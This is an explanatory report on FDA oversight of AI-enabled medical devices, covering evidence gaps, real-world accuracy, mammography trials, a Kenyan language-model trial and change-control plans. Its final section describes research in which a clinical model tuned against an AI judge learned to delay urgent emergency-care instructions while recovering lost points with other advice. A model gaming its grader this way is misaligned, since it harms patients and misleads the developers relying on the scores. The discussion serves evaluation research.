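| Study reported without its design | 259 of 505 | Unpublished, since the study exists |
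| No results by sex | 360 of 505 | Unknown, since the FDA may have them |
| No trial with a patient-centered primary endpoint found | 1,354 of 1,357 | Mostly missing, with some trials overlooked |

Based on Windecker and colleagues' figures, between 24% and 44% of the devices had no clinical study, depending on how many of the 180 devices with no information on this had one.

The public summary of a 510(k) is weak evidence of what the FDA saw. The company writes it, and although federal rules require enough detail to explain the basis for equivalence, the company may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It can also file a short statement instead of a summary and provide the supporting information on request. Salih and colleagues accept that a missing item does not prove that a company failed to do the work.

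When evidence on patient outcomes is not public, it probably was never collected. The 510(k) route does not normally require this evidence, so companies have little reason to collect it before clearance, and a company with a trial showing that its software saved lives would want to publicize it. Companies have less reason to publicize disappointing trials, so some unfavorable results may be unpublished.

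The FDA's files are more likely than the public summaries to contain details about test populations. A review of 692 devices, cited by Salih and colleagues, found that only 3.6% of summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the validation data. Companies often have at least some of this information because the FDA's reviewers ask about it, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software can't see it and has to ask the company or test the product on its own patients.

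In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA recommends that public summaries state that the device uses AI, describe the type of model, and give the size, source and demographics of the development and validation data. It also offers a template for a model card, a short standard description of a model's performance and limits. These recommendations are not binding. If finalized, they might make summaries more informative, but they would not lead to new outcome trials.

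### Why the FDA does not require a clinical study for every use

In 1997 Congress directed the FDA to consider the "least burdensome" way for a company to show that its device meets the legal standard. In a 510(k) review, the agency may ask only for information it needs to judge whether the device is equivalent to the predicate. It can request clinical data when laboratory tests and archived cases are not enough to judge equivalence, but it cannot require a trial just because doctors would be interested in the result.

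In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), FDA scientists Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues explain how this applies to imaging, giving their own views and not the agency's policy. Many imaging products have very general indications, such as producing images of the whole body. Radiologists may use them to look for hundreds of conditions, and a separate clinical study for each would be "not least burdensome". The FDA therefore accepts physical laboratory tests, overall ratings of image quality and sample images, including for AI that sharpens scans or reconstructs them from less data.

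The argument is reasonable, but the paper also describes a study by Jensen and colleagues that shows what such evidence can miss. Three radiologists looked for liver metastases, tumors that have spread from elsewhere, on CT scans. They rated low-dose images reconstructed with AI slightly better than standard-dose images (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5), but they found only 136 of 161 tumors (84.5%) on the AI images, compared with 159 (98.8%) on the standard ones. The study changed both the radiation dose and the reconstruction method, so the lower dose may explain part of the difference in detection.

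Delfino and colleagues warn that doctors cannot assume anyone has tested a generally indicated device for their purpose. A company may study one task and add it to the indications, but has little commercial reason to do so if hospitals already use the general product for that task.

The argument is less convincing for software with a single purpose. A lung-nodule detector has one main task, so one well-designed study could cover most of its use, and the FDA often already expects a reader study. Whether that study should follow patients instead of readers depends more on the 510(k) standard than on burden. The standard requires the company to match a predicate, and if no earlier device in the chain had to improve patients' health, an outcome trial is hard to justify as necessary. Some in the industry want even less testing, and one company has petitioned the FDA to exempt certain radiology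 AI from 510(k) review.

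## Do results from reader studies hold up in clinical use?

For many cleared devices, a reader study on archived scans is the best evidence available when sales begin. The software's own accuracy often holds up in hospitals, though it drops for small or unusual findings. The benefit to clinicians is less dependable, and few researchers have measured the benefit to patients.

The FDA wrote in 2025 that retrospective tests and static benchmarks do not effectively predict how devices will behave in changing clinical environments, according to *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The causes the agency named include users' behavior, how well a device fits hospital workflow, and changes in patients and data.

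### Why practice can differ from the study

Adding diseased cases to a reader study changes the share of the software's alarms that are correct, and can also change the kind of disease in the test. Archives contain only cancers that someone eventually found. If the set contains mostly large tumors and few faint ones, the measured sensitivity will be higher than in practice.

The readers also know that their decisions won't affect any patient's care. They won't be sued for missing a cancer or recalling a healthy woman, so they may use a different threshold for calling a scan abnormal. Most work without a backlog or interruptions, and it is hard to say whether this makes the software look more or less useful than it would be in a clinic. Software might help a hurried radiologist more, by catching what they overlook, or less, because they have no time to examine and dismiss its false marks.

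*Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI*, a 2025 review, describes seven studies of software in actual use. All seven found lower accuracy than in the published validation, with the AUC falling by 5% to 31%. Differences in how scanner manufacturers label image files caused failures in 43% of first attempts to install the software. Differences between hospitals' patients and equipment may explain part of the fall in accuracy. Some of it would probably have occurred anyway, because companies and journals tend to publish the most favorable results, and repeat tests then usually come out lower.

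Over-reliance can take longer to develop than a reader study lasts. In the pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected far fewer of the software's positive findings by the second year.

Finally, a hospital may use a product outside its label. For example, the FDA clears triage programs on the assumption that a radiologist will still read every scan in full. If the radiologist skims the scans that the program did not flag, the program is in effect being used to identify normal scans, which a test of its triage role does not cover.

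### What an alarm is worth when disease is rare

Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, falls as a disease becomes rarer. The table shows results for the same software, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in three groups of 10,000 people.

| People with the disease | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
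| 1,000 (one in ten) | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 50 (5 in 1,000) | 45 | 995 | 4% |

In the last row, the software catches 45 of the 50 diseased people and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,950 healthy ones. The general formula, with prevalence meaning the share of people who have the disease, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

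Sensitivity and specificity are the same in all three rows, so a low predictive value in a hospital does not necessarily mean the software has become less accurate. When half the cases are diseased, one alarm in ten is false. When 5 in 1,000 are diseased, there are about 22 false alarms for each correct one, and clinicians may reasonably learn to dismiss the alarms. For half the alarms to be correct at that frequency, the software would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

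Stroke software shows the same effect with real patients. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* tested a program that looks for a blocked large artery in the brain. In a first group of 159 patients from specialist stroke centers, 105 of whom had a blockage, 92% of the program's alarms were correct. In a second group, which included everyone who came to one hospital with a suspected stroke, sensitivity and specificity held up but the share of correct alarms fell. The team calculated that, with the first group's accuracy, about 72% of alarms would be correct if 30% of patients had a blockage.

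Lung cancer is much rarer on ordinary chest X-rays. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* describes a British comparison of seven commercial programs on 5,235 patients, 1.4% of whom had lung cancer. Depending on the program, 1.5% to 28.4% of alarms were correct, and sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. Disease frequency cannot explain these differences, because all seven programs analyzed X-rays from the same patients. Only one program, qXR, had FDA clearance.

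### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The longest test of whether such software works in practice began in 1998, when the FDA granted premarket approval to the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms. The program marked suspicious areas on a digitized mammogram, and the radiologist decided whether each mark needed follow-up. The FDA based its approval on promising studies of selected mammograms.

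In a 2003 reader study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms. Of these, 31 had originally been judged negative, but the women were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. With marks from the detection software, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of the readings where it was present, up from 32.2%. They also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%.

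That trade-off looks reasonable when a quarter of the women have cancer. If only 5 in 1,000 have cancer, the same changes would find about 0.5 more cancers and recall about 70 more healthy women per 1,000, or about 140 more false recalls for each extra cancer found. The study deliberately used hard cases, so this is only a rough estimate, but it could have been calculated before most clinics bought the software.

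Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, raised its payment for computer-aided detection in 2002, which helped the technology spread. Radiologists used the software on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, but on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population by 2008.

Three large studies, published in 2007, 2011 and 2015, then looked at everyday screening. The first and third used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram records to cancer registries. NEJM Clinician summarizes the second.

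| | 2007 study | 2011 study | 2015 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 1998–2002 | 1998–2006 | 2003–2009 |
| Mammograms | 429,345 | 1.6 million | 625,625 |
| Facilities | 43, of which 7 adopted the software | 90, of which 25 used the software | 66 |
| Comparison | Before and after adoption | Before and after adoption | Readings without and with the software |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% to 84.0%, not significant | No change | 87.3% without, 85.3% with, not significant |
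| Specificity | 90.2% to 87.2% | 91.9% to 91.4% | 91.4% without, 91.6% with, not significant |

In the 2007 study, biopsies rose by about 20% after facilities adopted the software, while cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. The AUC, adjusted for differences among patients, radiologists and facilities, was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. The researchers estimated that finding each additional cancer would require about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies. However, only 156 women screened with the software developed cancer, too few to rule out a real gain in sensitivity. The researchers estimated that a conclusive study would need about 750,000 mammograms.

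The 2015 study was better placed to answer because it covered digital mammograms, whereas much of the earlier evidence came from film, and included 3,159 women with cancer. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, sensitivity was 89.6% without it and 83.3% with it. The researchers urged caution about this subgroup analysis and could not rule out that clinics used the software for more difficult mammograms.

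The loss of specificity shrank from three percentage points to half a point and then to zero, perhaps because the software improved or radiologists learned to ignore it. No study found a significant gain in sensitivity, which may be because cancer is rare. At best, the software would reveal one missed cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who dismisses thousands of false marks may well dismiss the correct one too. Other experiments found that radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible cancer if the software had not marked it.

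This history shows that software can stay approved, covered by insurance and in near-universal use for more than a decade without evidence that it improves screening. By 2015 Americans were spending over $400 million a year on the older software. The history does not show that current products fail, because modern AI is trained on far more images and places fewer false marks.

### The Swedish trial

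In some countries two radiologists read each mammogram, and software can replace one of them. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) tested this with older software in a randomized trial of 31,057 women. One reader using the software found almost the same share of cancers as two readers without it. The trial did not test whether one reader with the software does better than one reader alone, which was the question for US clinics.

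The strongest evidence on modern AI comes from Sweden, where the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the rest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

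That result was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They matter because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial aimed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than the rate without it. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its goal, but the data are also compatible with no improvement.

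| Result | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, both those found at screening and those that appeared between screenings (interval cancers), that screening caught. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while the number of interval cancers fell only from 93 to 82. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers and prevented about 11 from appearing between screenings. Many of the rest would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have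 caused harm. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many cancers belong to each group, and the trial did not measure deaths.

Radiologists' screen-reading workload also fell, by 44% according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Despite that headline, the trial found no increase in interval cancers. The article notes that no other randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported results by then.

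### Why the US cannot simply adopt the result

The Swedish MASAI trial saved labor mostly by reducing second readings of screening mammograms. In the US, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. A typical US clinic could use the AI to assist that radiologist, but the trial did not compare one reader using AI with one reader alone. To save as much labor as the trial did, the clinic would have to let software clear some mammograms without a radiologist, which the trial also did not test.

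American radiologists also recall far more women than Swedish radiologists do. MASAI's figures imply that about 30% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer. In the 2015 US study, radiologists using the older software recalled patients after 51,087 mammograms, and 2,145 of those patients (about 4%) had cancer. AI might help more in the US by reducing needless recalls, or its marks might lead radiologists who already recall many women to recall even more.

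Screening intervals also differ. Sweden generally invites women for screening every 1.5 to 2 years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the 2015 US study, about 70% of the mammograms were done about a year after an earlier one. Annual screening leaves less time for interval cancers to appear, so the same software would have fewer to prevent.

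Tests of AI working alone give some idea of what the Swedish approach would involve in a single-reader system. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes a study by Milch and colleagues in which the AI caught 74.4% of cancers and would have recalled 14.0% of women. The American radiologists in the 2015 study recalled roughly 9%. Counting intermediate-risk results as positive raised the AI's sensitivity to 94.0% and its recall rate to 41.8%. Of the women the AI called negative, 99.8% had no cancer, which is only slightly above the 99.5% that a program calling every mammogram normal would score at a rate of five cancers per 1,000 women.

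A narrower but still valuable result from MASAI does carry over. In a live screening program with ordinary workloads, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than two radiologists without it and raised no more false alarms, an improvement the old software never produced.

### Cleared devices in hospitals

The most direct check on a cleared device would compare the accuracy its maker submitted to the FDA with its accuracy in hospitals. This is hard to do from public documents because many omit even the study design, as Windecker and colleagues found. Researchers instead compare published validation studies with later measurements, as the prostate MRI review did, or measure a product's accuracy on hospital patients.

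*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled 12 studies of commercial systems for detecting brain bleeds. Overall sensitivity was 89.9% and specificity 95.1%, slightly better than for research algorithms. Sensitivity was 94.8% for bleeding inside the brain tissue but 83.5% for subdural bleeding, which collects between the brain and its outer covering.

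An Emory University study of one FDA-cleared program, covering 101,944 head CT scans from 17 hospitals, also found that sensitivity depends on the kind of bleed. *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI* (Willemink, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that supplies imaging data, summarizes the study. Specificity was 97.6%. Sensitivity dropped substantially for bleeds that were under 10 millimeters, confined to one part of the head, or older. Radiologists also find these bleeds difficult, so the software was weakest where help would be most useful. A language model extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and people checked some of them, so a bleed that both the radiologist and the software missed would not have counted as an error.

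*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, a 2025 review of AI products for detecting brain bleeds, found that several performed worse in prospective studies than in retrospective ones. In one study it covers, the software failed to process 5.5% of the scans that showed bleeding.

Results for blood clots in the lungs have held up better. *Performance of FDA-Approved AI Algorithms in Detecting Acute Pulmonary Embolism* pooled six retrospective studies of FDA-authorized software on real patients. Sensitivity was generally above 90% and specificity was often above 95%. The software also worked on scans in which the contrast dye had spread poorly and on lungs damaged by COVID-19. But the studies varied a great deal, so a hospital cannot assume that its own results would match the average.

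An independent test in London supports the favorable view. Radiologists sometimes overlook clots on scans ordered for another reason, such as checking on a cancer. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* tested an FDA-cleared program from Aidoc on the past scans of 5,042 patients. The program showed high sensitivity and specificity and found 11 clots that were missing from the original reports. The patients were in ordinary care and few had clots, which makes the result more persuasive than one from a test set with extra positive cases. The test was retrospective, so it cannot show whether radiologists would have acted on the alerts.

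A lung-nodule program did much worse at Massachusetts General Hospital. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) compared the program's output with radiology reports that radiologists had rechecked for the study. The two fully disagreed in 52.3% of cases and partly disagreed in another 31.7%, which leaves 16% in full agreement. These figures are not ordinary error rates, because the researchers scored each exam as a whole on the presence, size and density of nodules, so one wrong measurement could count against an otherwise correct result. They also tested only one vendor's product and did not calculate sensitivity or specificity. Even so, a radiologist who relied on the program's measurements would often have been misled, and the program's FDA clearance did not indicate this.

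*Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a 2026 review, cites a multicenter study in which a commercial stroke triage program caught more than 87.3% of blockages in the first segment of the brain's main artery but only 69.2% in the second. In routine use, false alerts can occur in 20% to 30% of cases. A maker that tests mainly on first-segment blockages will report a higher detection rate than a hospital that sees blockages in both segments.

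Across these products, accuracy held up best for easy-to-see findings with a clear answer, such as a clot that blocks an artery, and worst when the finding was small or the software also had to measure something.

### When accurate software changes little

Triage software is meant to speed up care, but the speed of care also depends on everything else in the hospital. *CATalyze-AI*, a 2026 study of a network of smaller hospitals that refer stroke patients to a larger center for clot removal, compared care before and after the network installed an AI triage tool. Decisions to transfer patients were no faster afterward. The smaller hospitals were also ordering more detailed scans by then, so the study cannot isolate the AI's effect, but the expected savings from avoiding those scans did not appear.

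Brain-bleed programs have had similar results. In a prospective study by Savage and colleagues, cited in the systematic review of commercial products, radiologists using the software did not detect more bleeds or finish reports sooner. In another study in the review, timely detection did not lead doctors to escalate treatment any faster. Software that moves a scan up the queue helps little if the queue is short or the radiologist would have found the bleed anyway.

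The effect can be large where the software removes a step that patients often skip. A US trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024 randomly assigned 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to either an eye exam at the diabetes clinic with the retina software IDx-DR or the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the second. This was mainly because nobody in the first group had to make another appointment, and only partly because of the software's accuracy. The FDA had authorized the product for people aged 22 and over, so the trial also tested a use outside the label. It did not measure effects on patients' sight.

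### A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

Language models have produced some of the largest gains in controlled studies. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students diagnosed written cases of joint and immune diseases. Students with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. No student without the model correctly diagnosed one of the cases, a rare disease of the blood vessels.

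The best evidence on real care comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years instead of completing a medical degree. A tool called AI Consult checks their notes in the electronic record and warns them of possible mistakes. The clinics are outside the FDA's jurisdiction, but the tool resembles those that American developers hope to sell.

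An early version of one clinical decision support tool helped and harmed in similar numbers of cases. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. The tool had given actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 records, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was fully resolved in the final notes.

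Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, later reported more encouraging results. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study counted errors in the notes, which don't necessarily lead to patient harm.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at 16 clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool and analyzed 9,347 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

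After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted result was statistically significant. The researchers' estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

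Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that clinicians with the tool were more likely than those without it to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about four cents per patient.

Outcomes did not change despite better notes partly because there was little left to improve. Most patients had infections or fevers, and only 2% of the control group had a treatment failure. The rheumatology experiment used cases that the students found very difficult, where help could make a great difference. Such cases are rare in clinics, just as cancers are rare in screening programs.

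Clinicians also made limited use of the advice. Experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those visits and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of the visits. A good part of the lost benefit may have come from clinicians trusting the tool too little, whereas laboratory studies of automation bias concentrate on excessive trust.

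The trial found no safety problem, but it was too small to detect rare harms. Six patients died and 27 were hospitalized, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. Simulations based on the results suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

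## What must be tested again when the software changes?

A clinical study tests one version of a product, but software is easy to change. Most makers of AI-enabled devices avoid this problem by locking the model before they sell it, so that it doesn't learn from new patients. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI after sale, marketed devices are generally locked, although machine learning would let them adapt.

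FDA rules encourage makers to lock a device's model, meaning to leave it unchanged after authorization. The agency authorizes a device on evidence about one model, and retraining produces a different model that may make different errors. The maker of a 510(k) device must file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, which generally needs a supplement to the original application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The maker documents lesser changes in its own quality system.

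A locked model may do worse when hospitals buy new scanners if it was not trained on images from them. If every fix needs a new FDA submission, the manufacturer may leave a known weakness in place.

### The predetermined change control plan

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device. The plan lists future changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and the maker can then make them without one if it follows the plan. The FDA published *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its final guidance on such plans for AI, in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025 with a new version of the same title (2025). Both versions describe the same three parts, which the 2024 text explains in detail:

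1. Description of modifications: the maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it expects. It also states how often it will update the device, whether the updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same one.
2. Modification protocol: the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria set in advance, release the update and inform users.
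3. Impact assessment: the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include improving accuracy with more data, making the device compatible with new equipment, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients it already covers. Every change must stay within the device's intended use, and most must stay within its indications. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 review, cautions that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted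 replacement of the model.

Under a plan, the FDA reviews the maker's method in advance instead of the result of each change. The maker still produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but keeps it in its records. When it next files a submission, the FDA expects a summary of the changes but does not intend to review their adequacy again. The safety of an update therefore depends on how strict the protocol is and whether the maker follows it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

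### An X-ray program and a new machine

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is triage software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The maker validated the software on certain X-ray machines and has a plan that allows it to retrain the model and add more machines.

The FDA's example has no figures, so suppose the maker's pass mark is that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 85% for both sensitivity and specificity. The maker sets aside 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 600 with correctly placed ones from the new machine, plus 400 with misplaced tubes from the old machines, and uses none of them for training.

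| Test | Original version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, new machine | 82% (78% to 85%) | 91% (88% to 93%) |
| Specificity, new machine | 90% (87% to 92%) | 89% (86% to 91%) |
| Sensitivity, old machines | 92% (89% to 94%) | 90% (87% to 93%) |

The original version fails on the new machine. The retrained version passes all three tests, so the maker can release it without a new submission, but must document the change, update the labeling and tell users. If the retrained version had failed, the maker would have had to record the failure and withhold the update. It could have repeated the test only if it had found a cause of the failure unrelated to the plan.

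In the last row, retraining lowered sensitivity on the old machines by two points. If the maker compared each update only with the previous version and accepted a two-point loss every time, sensitivity could fall by ten points after five updates. The FDA therefore recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the most recent one. It also recommends testing the whole device, because a change to one function can affect another.

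In the FDA's example, the maker uses the same X-rays to train the software to detect a collapsed lung as well. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the maker still needs a new submission because the plan did not include that function. The FDA applies similar limits in its other examples.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms without an unacceptable loss of sensitivity | Claiming that the retrained model can predict instability before it begins |
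| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Adding smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |

The ventilator example is the strictest of these. The plan included the change, but the maker could not carry out the test it had promised.

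An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, followed much the same pattern. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same preset targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the locked test set, and the maker had to show that the new version performed no worse in subgroups than the previous one. The subgroup condition matters because a new version can meet the original targets and still be less accurate than the one it replaces.

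### Few devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The share may be rising. IntuitionLabs cites a count by Innolitics in which 10.2% of new clearances in 2025 had a plan, though both are commercial sources.

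| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The FDA's files may contain the missing elements, since public summaries often leave out what a maker submitted. Among plans that described how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on labeling or instructions for use, 33% on a notice in the software and 30% on direct correspondence. A radiologist is much more likely to see a notice on the screen than a revised instruction manual.

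Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity and attribute it to barriers that nobody has yet identified. The requirements themselves may be barriers, since a maker has to know what it will want to change, and how it will test the change, before the first version is on sale. The FDA can also authorize a device after the maker withdraws a deficient plan, so the count may miss makers that proposed a plan and then dropped it. Uptake abroad may depend on other regulators, which now have a common model. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finalized principles for adopting such plans in August 2026, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

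### Which version did the study test?

A trial can take longer than the software version it tests stays current. The Swedish mammography trial reported its main result three years after enrollment ended, so the software it tested was at least that old by then. A hospital that buys the current version has to ask how much the maker has changed it since the trial.

A hospital that has kept its test scans can easily run the new version on them and compare the results. Results from reader studies are harder to carry over, because fewer false marks may change how much radiologists trust the software. The FDA tells makers to consider whether stored cases are enough to test a change, or whether users need to work with the new version.

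The FDA recommends that labeling describe the changes made, the data behind them and the device's current performance. A new version generally also needs a new unique device identifier, the code that distinguishes one model of a device from another. Researchers can therefore usually find out which version they tested. A trial report should give the version, the identifier, the threshold setting and the date of any update during the study. The plan covers only changes the maker makes, not those made by a research team.

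Updates during a trial cause more trouble. If the software updates itself in March, patients enrolled in January receive a different intervention from those enrolled in June. If the maker adapts the device to each hospital, a trial at ten hospitals may be testing ten versions. The simplest solution is to use one version throughout the trial. Otherwise, the researchers should analyze each period or site separately, which leaves fewer patients in each comparison.

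IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) lists missing version control among the risks of AI-enabled devices. It also mentions that an outside supplier may change a general-purpose model inside the device, and that the device maker may not control those changes.

Software updates also affect how competitors show that their products are equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate has been updated, a competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorized, not the updated version now in hospitals. The updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

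### How test data wear out

A test set tends to overstate a model's performance if developers also used it to choose that model. Suppose a maker retrains its model 20 times and tries every version on the same 200 X-rays with misplaced tubes. Each version would catch 85% of such cases in the long run, but some will do better on these 200 by luck. If the versions miss different X-rays, the best of them will typically catch about 90%. If the maker picks this version and reports 90%, its customers will still see 85%.

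Makers usually protect the test set by choosing between candidates on separate tuning data and running only the chosen one on the sealed set. But a maker with a PCCP may update its device for years, and collecting a new test set each time is expensive. The FDA asks makers that plan to reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it and how they will replace old data, since even a sealed set eventually stops resembling current patients and equipment.

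### When a language model chooses the update

Choosing between versions is harder when the software writes text, because there is no single correct answer. Clinicians can review the text, but not as fast as the software produces it. Developers therefore use AI judges, which are models that grade another system's output against stated criteria.

In the November 2026 perspective article *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues argue that a judge used to select updates also changes the system it measures. If a team keeps the version with the highest score, or trains the model on the judge's verdicts, it favors whatever the judge rewards, including errors the judge cannot detect. The score may then keep rising while care gets worse. This selection effect occurs even if the team only compares a few prompts informally and keeps the best-scoring one.

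The main example is an AI scribe, a program that drafts notes of medical visits. One of its notes omits the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions, the note passes, and selection by score may make such omissions more common. Adding the criterion may not be enough, because in a cited study of eight judge designs, the judges were good at spotting added or altered facts but little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed.

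A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss every unsafe one. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that passes all five and wrongly fails five safe notes still agrees with the clinicians on 90.

Studies of systems tuned in this way give the argument some support. In one, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to the judge, but by only 13.1 points according to a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. In another, a model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers were rated less appropriate than the untrained model's on clinical experts' criteria that it had not trained on.

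Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that a judge may be used to select a candidate change, but that the change should reach patients only if independent clinical evidence supports it. The team should compare the new version directly with the one it would replace, on sealed cases not used in development. The assessors should be independent of the judge's developers and should not know which version they are rating or how the judge scored it. The team should set the acceptance criteria in advance and examine harms and subgroups separately.

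The amount of evidence would depend on the risk. A blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored release might be enough for a narrow, low-risk change. A broad, high-risk change that is hard to reverse would need a prospective study in the intended workflow. For an update under a PCCP, the maker would document this independent evaluation in its modification protocol. The FDA's guidance on PCCPs calls for sealed test data and justified reference standards, but it sets no thresholds for AI judges.

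Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is new. Preprints account for 19 of their 66 references, and several claims rely mainly on these. Neither of the two studies they cite on models trained to satisfy medical rubrics measured harm to patients. They present their requirements as proposals whose feasibility and benefits still need testing. One author co-founded a company that develops infrastructure for autonomous clinical AI.

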